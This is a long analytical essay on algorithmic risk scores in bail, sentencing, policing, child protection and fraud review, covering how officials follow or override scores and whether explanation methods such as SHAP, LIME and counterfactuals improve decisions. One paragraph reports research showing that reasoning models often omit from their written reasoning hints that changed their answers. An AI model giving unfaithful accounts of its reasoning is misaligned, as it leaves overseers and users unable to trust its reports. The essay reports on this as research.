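Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reasons that if recommendations only give judges information, adding one to a prediction they already have should not change their decisions. She compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a lenient recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Decisions without money bail rose by 50% in the first group relative to the second. The increase was about 40% for cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk, where defendants had similar scores.

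Some of that increase might have come from judges who had ignored the predictions until the law required them to look. To estimate how often this had happened, Albright compared how sharply decisions changed at the boundary between low and moderate risk before and after the policy. The label changes at that boundary, but the recommendation doesn't. The comparison implied that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she estimated the effect of the recommendation itself at 30–40% for cases near the upper boundary.

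She also looked at people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed software to recognize these defendants as low risk, yet decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's preferred explanation is that a recommendation to release lets a judge share the blame with whoever designed it if the person released then commits a crime. Her results fit this explanation and are strong evidence against the idea that recommendations influence judges only by informing them. But she infers the motive from the decisions. A judge who thought they should obey the legislature, or who had a few minutes per case and took the suggested option, would have made much the same decisions.

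Other evidence she cites suggests that recommendations influence decisions. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied American sentencing guidelines and found that when officials miscalculated the recommended sentence, the mistake affected the actual one. At Immigration and Customs Enforcement, releases fell by half after the agency's tool stopped recommending them, although its predictions changed at the same time.

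*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that judges used scores as cover in the opposite direction, citing them selectively to justify punitive conditions while under pressure to clear cases, protect the public and withstand scrutiny. If judges cite a score mainly when it supports what they were already inclined to do, a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that the score influenced them. In Spain, a Seville judge refused a restraining order to Stefany González Escarraman in 2016, citing her negligible risk score and her husband's clean record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Citing the score did not protect the state from liability, and in 2020 her family won a judgment against it for failing to assess her risk properly.

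### When judges have a different goal

An override can be sound even if the prediction is right. Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) use Virginia and Kentucky as case studies of how much a tool's effects depend on the judge. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, they found that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

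Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the risk score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score may accept the prediction. Counting that decision as an error would be wrong because the sentence also depends on blame, which the score does not measure.

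*Judging Risk*, which includes a survey of judges, found that judges varied widely in their use of risk assessment and disagreed about its place in sentencing. If a state introduces a single tool, each judge may therefore use it differently.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The Public Safety Assessment is simple enough to calculate by hand. It adds up whole-number weights for nine risk factors, which its designers derived from 750,000 cases. More than 40 American counties use it, according to Albright. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports preliminary results from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial randomized whether the judge received the assessment in each of 1,891 cases.

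Receiving the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. The judge may have been more lenient with women and stricter with men whom the tool rated as risky, but Imai and colleagues treat these results as suggestive. A follow-up analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), found that the tool's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of cash bail decisions. Following the tool alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge.

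This study has the cleanest design among the court studies because its two sets of cases differed only by chance. But it covers a single county, where judges remained free to ignore the advice. A statewide policy that names a default may influence judges in a way that an extra sheet of paper does not, so the result does not contradict Albright's.

### Why police and judges behave differently

Several differences between the settings could explain why Spanish officers override risk scores much less often than Kentucky's judges, but the studies have tested only one of them well.

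| | Spanish police | Kentucky bail judges | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the default | The level applies automatically, and officers can only raise it | A recommendation that judges may reject | Tested by Albright in Kentucky |
| Blame for an error | Critics say the score relieves police of responsibility | A judge who follows the advice may share the blame | Fits Albright's results, but she did not measure it directly |
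| Cost of overriding | A higher level commits the police to more work | Little extra work for the judge | Suggested by the rules, not tested |
| Time | At least two hours for a report, but heavy caseloads | A few minutes | Suggested by reports from the pandemic |
| Independent information | Interviews, witnesses and records, much of which goes into the form | Details of the alleged offence and the defendant | Not tested in these studies |

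Time can't be the whole explanation, because the judges have far less of it per case and overrule the score more often. Workload may still matter within one police force. Eticas cites an observation that Spanish officers relied more on the software when the pandemic added to their work, and a police union told the Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. An officer in that position who raises a risk level creates compulsory tasks for an overstretched team, while accepting the level creates none. Accepting the score could therefore reflect either automation bias or a realistic judgement of how much work the team can take on.

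Independent information may matter more than the table suggests. A Spanish officer's main evidence is the interview, and most of it has already gone into the score through the form. Unless the officer noticed something the form doesn't ask about, they have little basis for an override. Officers may accept 95% of risk levels partly because the software is summarising what they just entered. In that case, urging them to override more often would achieve less than giving them time to gather new information.

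## How can a score be explained to the person reading it?

A Spanish police officer with the list of VioGén's weights could check a risk level by hand, but nobody could do that with the merchant's fraud model, which combines the results of many decision trees. For a model like that, someone has to produce a separate explanation of why the case received its score and show it with the score. There are several methods for doing this, and each can mislead a worker who doesn't know what the method compares.

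### A score that the reader can add up

An interpretable model is simple enough for its user to follow the whole calculation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a scorecard that estimates whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. A machine learning algorithm chose which facts the scorecard uses and how many points each is worth.

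| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrests above a second, higher cut-off | +1 |
| Prior arrests under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a 73.1% risk. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0 and has a 26.9% risk. Anyone reading the card can see that age accounts for the whole difference, and would probably notice if a clerk had entered the wrong age.

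The card is less simple than it looks, because each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. Going from 1 point to 2 raises the probability of arrest by 23 percentage points, but going from 3 to 4 raises it by only 7. The card also doesn't show why young people are arrested more often, or what a judge should do about it. But a judge who considers youth a reason for leniency can at least see that youth raised the score.

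### Splitting a score between two facts

A feature attribution divides a score among the input facts, giving each a positive or negative contribution. A common method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee adapted from game theory in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

Suppose a fraud model's average estimate, used as the baseline, is 0.10. The model estimates 0.20 when the only fact included is that the shipping and billing addresses differ, 0.15 when the only fact is that the account is new, and 0.40 when both are included. The address mismatch adds 0.10 if it is counted first and 0.25 if it is counted after the new account, so SHAP averages the two amounts.

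| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| B, then A | 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 |
| Average | 0.175 | 0.125 |

The contributions add up to 0.30, exactly the gap between the baseline and the score. For n facts, let v(S) be the model's estimate when it has only the facts in the set S. The contribution of fact i is then

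φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of facts in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the facts in S come before i. With two facts it is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way to divide the score that satisfies three conditions. First, the baseline and the contributions must add up to the score. Second, a missing fact must have a contribution of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a fact adds at least as much as before, whatever the other facts are, that fact's contribution must not fall.

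An analyst would see two bars, 0.175 for the address mismatch and 0.125 for the new account. If the addresses matched, the score would drop by 0.25, from 0.40 to 0.15, because the new account alone gives 0.15. An analyst reading the first bar could easily expect a drop of only 0.175. The bars also don't show that half of the total increase comes from the combination of the two. A model in which the mismatch always added 0.175 and the new account always added 0.125 would produce the same picture.

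SHAP bars don't show what causes risk. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried a display of these bars with child protection staff in Colorado. One screener couldn't understand why two parents' missing birth dates lowered the risk score. The bar may have described the model correctly, perhaps because families who have had little contact with the authorities have less complete records. But if a clerk entered the missing dates, the score could rise without the child being in any more danger.

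In practice, the contributions are usually approximations. Most models need a value for every fact, so when the software withholds a fact, it has to fill in a substitute value, typically from other cases. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the original approximations assume the facts are independent. Facts in family records are related, so mixing values from different families can create a 19-year-old mother with a 15-year-old child. The bars then partly reflect how the model scores people who could not exist.

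Displays also shorten the list of factors behind a score. The Colorado model had 461 inputs, while American credit agencies generally give at most four reasons for a score, according to *Towards algorithm auditing*. Four reasons are easier to read, but they may account for only a small part of the score.

### Why three past referrals can lower a child's score

Every SHAP bar depends on the baseline. *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021) gives an example from the Colorado project in which three past referrals for abuse lower a child's score because the average number of referrals in the database is far higher.

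The arithmetic is simple for a model that multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. If the facts are independent, the contribution of each one is

weight × (this child's value − the average value)

Suppose each past referral adds 2 percentage points to the estimated risk. The contributions, in percentage points, depend on which children supply the average.

| Past referrals | Average of 5 | Average of 1 |
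|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −2 |
| 3 | −4 | +4 |
| 8 | +6 | +14 |

The model treats every referral as a sign of higher risk in both columns. The child with three referrals gets a negative bar in the first column only because the average child has five, and a child with none would score even lower. A screener who sees "3 past referrals" listed as protective might reasonably decide that the model is broken or, worse, might conclude that past referrals are reassuring. A label such as "fewer past referrals than the average of 5" would prevent both mistakes.

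It isn't always obvious which comparison to use. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) explained the same card payment twice, first by comparing it only with legitimate payments and then only with fraudulent ones. The explanations changed noticeably for complex models such as random forests and neural networks, and less for simple ones. An analyst deciding whether a payment looks unusual probably wants the comparison with legitimate payments, while one checking whether it fits a known scam wants the comparison with fraudulent ones.

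### Testing small changes with LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates a complicated model with a simple one near a single case. Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier. The software makes many altered copies of the case, runs the original model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the case. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

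L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, L measures how badly g imitates it, π gives closer copies more weight, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The facts with the largest weights in g become the explanation.

If the case is a document, LIME removes words and records how the estimate changes. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a model that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on a quirk of the dataset that would not have helped with documents from elsewhere, a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy figure alone.

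LIME generates its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this makes the explanation uncertain. A worker who opened the same case twice could see different reasons unless the software saved the first set. The designers also have to decide how close a copy must be to the original case to count, and this choice can change the explanation.

SHAP and LIME can give different explanations of a score even when both describe the model correctly. Suppose a model adds 30 points to a payment's risk once a card has been used more than five times in a day, and this card has been used 20 times. If LIME's altered copies of the payment range from 18 to 22 uses, the score never changes and LIME gives the number of uses no importance. SHAP compares the payment with the average payment, so it attributes almost 30 points to the number of uses. The analyst would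 need SHAP's explanation to understand why the payment is in the queue.

Psychoula and colleagues at the security company OneSpan found milder disagreement in real data. For the same payment, LIME and SHAP picked similar sets of ten facts but ranked them differently. LIME's list included seven of the ten most important facts in a logistic regression, a simple weighted model, and SHAP's included eight. This doesn't establish that SHAP was more accurate, because the regression had only a 53.3% chance of ranking a fraudulent payment above a legitimate one, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

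Speed also matters in a busy queue. LIME took about five seconds to explain one score from the researchers' boosted-tree model, while SHAP took two to four minutes, depending on how many comparison payments it used.

### What would have changed the score?

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the facts that would have produced a different result. Rudin's example is a loan applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. An analyst might read that a payment's score would fall below the threshold if the addresses matched.

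Several counterfactuals can be true at once. In the SHAP example, suppose the threshold for review is 0.25. The score of 0.40 would fall to 0.15 if the addresses matched and to 0.20 if the account were old, so either change would take the payment out of the queue. If the display shows only the address counterfactual, an analyst may phone the buyer about the address and never look at the account. A colleague who is shown the other one could check the account and reach a different decision.

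A small change in the data may also be impossible in real life. Nobody can suddenly become ten years older or erase a past referral. In an early version of the Colorado display, staff could change a child's exact age without changing the age band, which the model treated as a separate fact, so the model could score a combination of age and age band that no child could have.

Counterfactuals are also easy to mistake for advice. A child's score might fall below the threshold without a parent's court record, but clearing the record wouldn't necessarily make the child safer. The Colorado screeners worried that colleagues would interpret the what-if display that way. They thought the display would be more useful for supervisors reviewing decisions afterwards.

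### Similar past cases

Showing staff a few similar cases seems more natural than showing them bars, but the software needs a definition of "similar". Zytek and colleagues' version gave all 461 facts equal weight, although many had almost no effect on the model's estimate. Two children could therefore count as similar because they matched on those facts. Other methods use the model itself to measure similarity. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes one, for one type of classifier, that lists past cases by how strongly each influenced the decision in either direction.

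Even well-chosen cases can mislead because there are so few of them. If three similar children each had a 20% chance of being removed from home, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that none was removed and a 49% chance that at least one was. Two screeners shown equally relevant cases could therefore form opposite impressions. The outcomes also depend on what officials decided at the time, and the Colorado screeners rejected the display partly because it could lead staff to repeat those decisions.

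### Summaries and reasons written by language models

A language model can summarise a caseworker's file or give reasons for a risk score. The two outputs look alike, but a good summary of the evidence may contain nothing about how a risk model used it.

Suppose Allegheny County gave a language model the caller's account, the family's records and a risk score of 19, then asked it why the score was so high. The language model might well cite a burn that the caller had described. That would match the file, but it would be a false explanation of the score, because the county's risk model doesn't use the caller's account. A screener who believed it would think the score already accounted for the burn.

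Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which decides who is barred from working with children, uses a language model only for summaries. Its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool summarises the evidence in a referral and cites the sources. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, quotes the government's transparency record, which the DBS published that October. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 cases a month, or 75 each. The summary is attached when they first open a case, but they make every decision themselves.

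The record lists over-reliance, inaccuracies and omissions among the risks. The DBS requires caseworkers to review the source material and uses automated checks to test whether the summary follows from the passages the software retrieved. Illingworth mainly objects that these checks can't detect when the software has failed to retrieve a page. A summary could leave out the most serious allegation and still have a correct citation for every sentence.

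The DBS tested the tool on invented data, 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real cases, but Illingworth found no published accuracy figure. If the tool left out something serious in 1% of cases, there would be a 24% chance of seeing no such omission in 140 cases. At 1,200 cases a month, the same rate would produce about 12 summaries with serious omissions.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of a similar tool, a language model that summarised asylum interviews. Specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The pilots provide little evidence of how caseworkers would cope with bad summaries, because they never saw the ones that specialists had caught. Even with those removed, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, although only 26 people answered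 the survey. The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from, which made them harder to check.

Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a campaign briefing, objects that caseworkers don't have to check the output against the original material. The Home Office replies that the tools can't replace any part of the decision process, and it found no sign that they affected the quality of decisions. Both can be true, because a caseworker may read the whole transcript and still give more attention to what came first in the summary.

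Language models can also give unreliable reasons for their own answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints in questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may do better. Explaining a separate risk model's score is harder still, because the language model has no access to the calculation unless someone supplies it.

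A safer arrangement is to give the language model a list of SHAP contributions and ask it only to put them into sentences. Staff could then check each sentence against a number. The explanation would still have all of SHAP's limitations, including its dependence on the choice of baseline.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks organisations should stop adding explanations to black boxes and use interpretable models instead when the stakes are high. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret.

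Her main argument is that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the worker can't tell which ones.

An explanation can predict a score well and still give the wrong reasons for it. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica built a simpler model to imitate it, found that race helped predict the scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS might not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could have produced the same pattern.

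Black boxes also make it harder to add information from outside the database. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so a judge has to allow for that separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is left out. A scorecard would make the omission obvious. Having more inputs also makes data entry mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 5% for a form with five.

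The argument about faithfulness is weaker against SHAP than against a separate model that imitates the original, because exact SHAP contributions always add up to the score. But they can hide how the facts combine, as the two bars in the fraud example did, and a worker may need to know this when one of the facts turns out to be wrong.

Companies sometimes defend keeping a model secret by arguing that people would game a published one. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should be hard to improve without real change, as when someone raises their credit score by becoming more creditworthy. This argument works for lending but not for fraud detection, because a thief who knew how points were assigned could get a better score by changing the shipping address while still committing fraud.

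### Images and letters don't fit on a scorecard

Scorecards need facts that mean something on their own, such as age or the number of past arrests. They are hard to apply to camera images, because no single pixel is evidence of a gun, and almost as hard to apply to letters. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a transparency record from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, describes a system that reads about 25,000 scanned documents a day and flags people who may need urgent help. A points system based on key words would miss someone who describes a crisis in unexpected terms.

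Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better on images and that interpretability is harder to define there, but she argues that designers can make these models somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy. She criticizes the usual alternative, a heat map, because it shows which parts of the image affected the result but not how the model used them. In her example, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly identical on the same picture of a dog.

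*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects more broadly that simple models can't adequately represent many real problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors should use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. That argument is persuasive if the opaque model is more accurate, but Rudin says it often isn't when the data consist of meaningful facts.

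Staff may need less explanation of an image model because they can look at the image. The safety staff who cancelled the Kenwood High School alert needed a clear view of the student's hand, and a list of the software's reasons would have added little. For letters, a language model could pick out specific facts, such as a mention of eviction, and a scorecard could add them up. Staff could check each fact against the letter, but they wouldn't be able to see why the model had missed a fact.

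### How much accuracy does a simple model lose?

For criminal records, a model simple enough to read may be almost as accurate as a complex one. Rudin describes a model with three rules that performs about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Interpretable results helped her team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did.

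Psychoula and colleagues' results on fraud data are more mixed. The second column below shows the chance that a model ranks a fraudulent payment above a legitimate one, and precision is the measure closest to positive predictive value.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Precision | Can a worker follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 53.3% | 0.891 | Yes |
| Decision tree | 70.6% | 0.762 | Only if it is small |
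| Random forest | 68.8% | 0.840 | No |
| Gradient boosting | 70.9% | 0.880 | No |

The decision tree ranked payments almost as well as gradient boosting, which combines many trees. But its precision was lower, which would mean more false alarms in a fraud queue. The paper doesn't report the tree's size. Logistic regression, the simplest model, ranked payments badly. The researchers used only 24 of the 433 available facts, mostly those whose meaning they could describe. A complex model might have gained more from the rest than a simple one, though an analyst could hardly use an explanation based on facts that nobody can interpret.

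Some models also fall between a scorecard and a black box. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists several that lenders can use, including explainable boosting machines, which give most facts their own curve and add up the results. A loan officer could see how risk changes with income without following hundreds of decision trees.

Rudin suggests banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that such a rule would leave very few black-box models in use. Rudin also makes a milder proposal, to require organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. An agency could ask for this without a law by requiring vendors to test a scorecard on the agency's past cases and report how many more true cases the complex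 model would catch for the same number of alerts.

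## Do explanations improve decisions?

A scorecard or a set of SHAP bars can make a score easier to follow, but in most experiments people have made decisions about as well with the score alone. The exceptions suggest that an explanation helps when it gives the reader something to check.

### Choosing the right comparison

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see a score and an explanation with people who see only the score. If the comparison is with people who see neither, any improvement may come entirely from the score. Suppose staff are right in 70% of cases when they see only the case data, 80% when they also see a score, and 79% when they see the data, a score and an explanation. Here the explanation lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point, even though staff who see both it and the score are 9 points more accurate than staff who see only the data.

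In a 2018 study by Lundberg and others, five anaesthetists used records of past operations to identify patients at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a model and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the study did not include a test of the model without the explanations, so the improvement may have come from the model alone.

A stricter experiment also includes a placebo, an explanation that looks real but has meaningless content. If people do equally well with the placebo, any benefit must come from having something extra to read, perhaps because it slows them down, rather than from the reasons given.

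Researchers also have to measure decisions, because asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others, which found that neither people's ratings of explanations nor their ability to guess the model's output predicted how well they would do the real task.

### A first test with fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with three professional analysts on the merchant's fraud queue. The analysts first reviewed payments using only the payment details, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation as well. Each explanation listed the six most influential facts according to SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a similar method for models made of decision trees. Facts that raised the risk appeared in red and those that lowered it in green.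 The researchers chose the payments so that half were fraudulent.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per payment | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 | −0.02 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 | 0.53 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 | 0.30 |
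| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 | 0.15 |

Analysts were 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points more accurate with an explanation than with the score alone. These gains weren't statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described them as if they were. The analysts were still most accurate without any output from the model.

The apparent benefit also depends heavily on the analysts' low accuracy with the score alone. They were right on 51% of only 200 payments, about the same as tossing a coin. If that figure was unusually low by chance, almost anything the researchers tried next would have looked like an improvement.

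The even split between fraudulent and legitimate payments causes another problem. Analysts used to a queue with little fraud learn to approve most payments, and with the score alone they approved about 77%. With the same rate of each type of error but only 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data alone and between 78% and 81% with explanations. Explanations would then have ranked above data alone instead of below it, without any change in how well the analysts recognised fraud.

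The evidence on consistency is weak. Agreement between the analysts disappeared when they saw the score and was highest with LIME, but the three analysts had only about 13 payments in common for each type of explanation, so a few different decisions could have changed the result. LIME also gave similar explanations for most payments, with one fact appearing in about 90% of them. Repeatedly reading the same reasons might make analysts agree more, even if the reasons aren't good.

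### The same analysts at a realistic fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first experiment, tested the same analysts again on payments they hadn't seen. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the real queue, and analysts could escalate a payment as well as approve or decline it. The researchers tested each of seven displays on 500 payments. Two displays were placebos, one with facts picked at random from the model's inputs and one with irrelevant facts such as the last two digits of an internet address.

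The main outcome was the share of possible revenue that the merchant lost because of wrong decisions. Approving a fraudulent payment counted as a loss of three times its value. Declining a legitimate one counted as a loss of 0.8 times its value, because the merchant had a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much:

0.5 + (0.1 × 3) = 0.8

With those costs, the threshold for declining a payment is 0.8 / (0.8 + 3), or about 21%. If fraudulent and legitimate payments were equally large on average, an analyst who approved every payment would lose about 13% of the possible revenue.

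| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment | Fraud caught | Payments escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Data, score and random facts | 9.0% | 56.3 | 38.7% | 1.2% |
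| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score made the analysts faster but did not significantly change how much money the merchant lost. It raised their accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%, mostly by helping them approve more legitimate payments. This saved little money because wrongly declining a payment cost the merchant less than approving a fraudulent one.

No explanation significantly reduced losses compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, by about 16 and 14 seconds per payment. When random facts replaced the explanations, the loss was 9.0%, almost the same as with the score alone and slightly lower than with any of the real explanations. This suggests that the content of the real explanations wasn't helping much.

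The timings include an assumed ten minutes for each escalation, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. Without that allowance, analysts spent about 38 seconds on each payment with the score alone and 42 to 53 seconds when they also had an explanation to read, whether real or fake.

The analysts rated the available information much lower when the explanations were placebos, made up of random or irrelevant facts, yet their decisions were about as good. They felt most confident with LIME, saying they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% for the score alone. But LIME also had the highest losses, although the difference was not significant. The same analysts had liked LIME least in the first experiment, so a merchant that relied on its staff's preferences could have rejected LIME after the first experiment and chosen it after the second.

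### Three analysts and a fixed order

These three analysts were the only ones available for this work at the partner organisation, so they were the right participants, but the experiment can't show how typical they are. Each display included only about 75 fraudulent payments, so the fall in the share of fraud caught from 49% to about 39% amounts to eight payments. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the experiment could also have missed a real improvement of the same size.

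The analysts saw the displays in a fixed order, starting with the payment data, then the score, then the explanations, with SHAP first and the placebos last. They approved about 72% of payments at the start and 86% at the end. They may have become tired or learned to ignore the explanations, so the low detection rate with irrelevant facts might be partly because those facts came last.

The analysts also had little time to learn. Managers usually tell them which payments they got wrong, but they had no such feedback during the experiment. In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they worked faster once they stopped using explanations that made no sense. Another checked each explanation carefully and expected to speed up as they came to trust the explanations. Months of practice might therefore produce a benefit that reviewing 500 payments did not.

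The explanations also mainly covered payments for which the model's score was inconclusive, though those are the payments people review. Amarasinghe and colleagues give good evidence that adding standard explanations to this queue was not worthwhile, at least without training, but they do not show that explanations never help fraud analysts.

### Students, online volunteers and doctors

Experiments with more participants have mostly had similar results. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 102 students to judge alerts from a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. The students judged each alert with the model's confidence score, then again with SHAP bars added. They were right 59% of the time before seeing the bars and 61% afterwards.

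The researchers also tested whether the two results were close enough to count as equal, and concluded that the true difference was less than five percentage points. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, which may only mean that the experiment was too small. The students had studied machine learning, so the bars shouldn't have confused them, and they got a second look at each alert. Both should have made the explanations more likely to help.

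In a second experiment by Weerts and colleagues, with 57 participants, the bars changed what people thought about. For one alert about a pupil's maths grade, 11 of the 29 participants who saw the bars mentioned the pupil's absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see them. Accuracy did not detectably improve, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

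*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) studied people without specialist training. It asked 1,156 online workers to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. One group saw a score and a list of the facts that had raised or lowered it most. They predicted better than people who saw no score, but no better than people who saw the score alone. None of the displays in the study helped people judge how accurate the model was, or rely on it more when it was more accurate.

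The most successful display had no explanation. Participants wrote down their own forecast, then saw the score and could change their answer. Agudo suggested something similar for Spanish police officers, although online workers making 40 forecasts each face very different pressures from an officer protecting a real victim.

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, tried four kinds of explanation with 559 online workers who estimated defendants' chances of committing another crime before trial. Two were based on SHAP and two on counterfactuals. To measure the benefit, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between people working without a score and the model each display closed:

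gain = (S_t − S_B) / (S_R − S_B)

Here S_t is the average forecasting score with a given display, S_B is the average without any help, and S_R is the model's own score. The risk score alone closed 56% of the gap between S_B and S_R. The displays with explanations closed between 38% and 54%, and none was significantly better than the risk score alone.

The one promising exception was a display of three varied counterfactuals. When the model was wrong, people who saw this display made significantly better forecasts than those who saw only the score. One participant, for example, noticed that the algorithm would have rated a defendant as lower risk if he had committed more juvenile offences. But the display closed only 45% of the gap overall, so the improvement when the model was wrong did not lead to better forecasts across all cases. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested four displays on several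 outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one would succeed by chance.

Doctors have far more independent knowledge than these volunteers, but a biased model misled them too. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with breathing failure and decided whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI models in the experiment were deliberately biased. For example, one predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays, which should have revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant areas.

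| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without a model (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model and heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model and heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps may have helped slightly, but the 2.3-point improvement with the biased models could easily be due to chance. Even if it was real, it offset only about a fifth of the harm those models did. Many doctors apparently didn't conclude that a prediction was bad when the heat map highlighted the wrong place, which is consistent with Rudin's criticism of heat maps.

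### A clear rule can distract from a bad one

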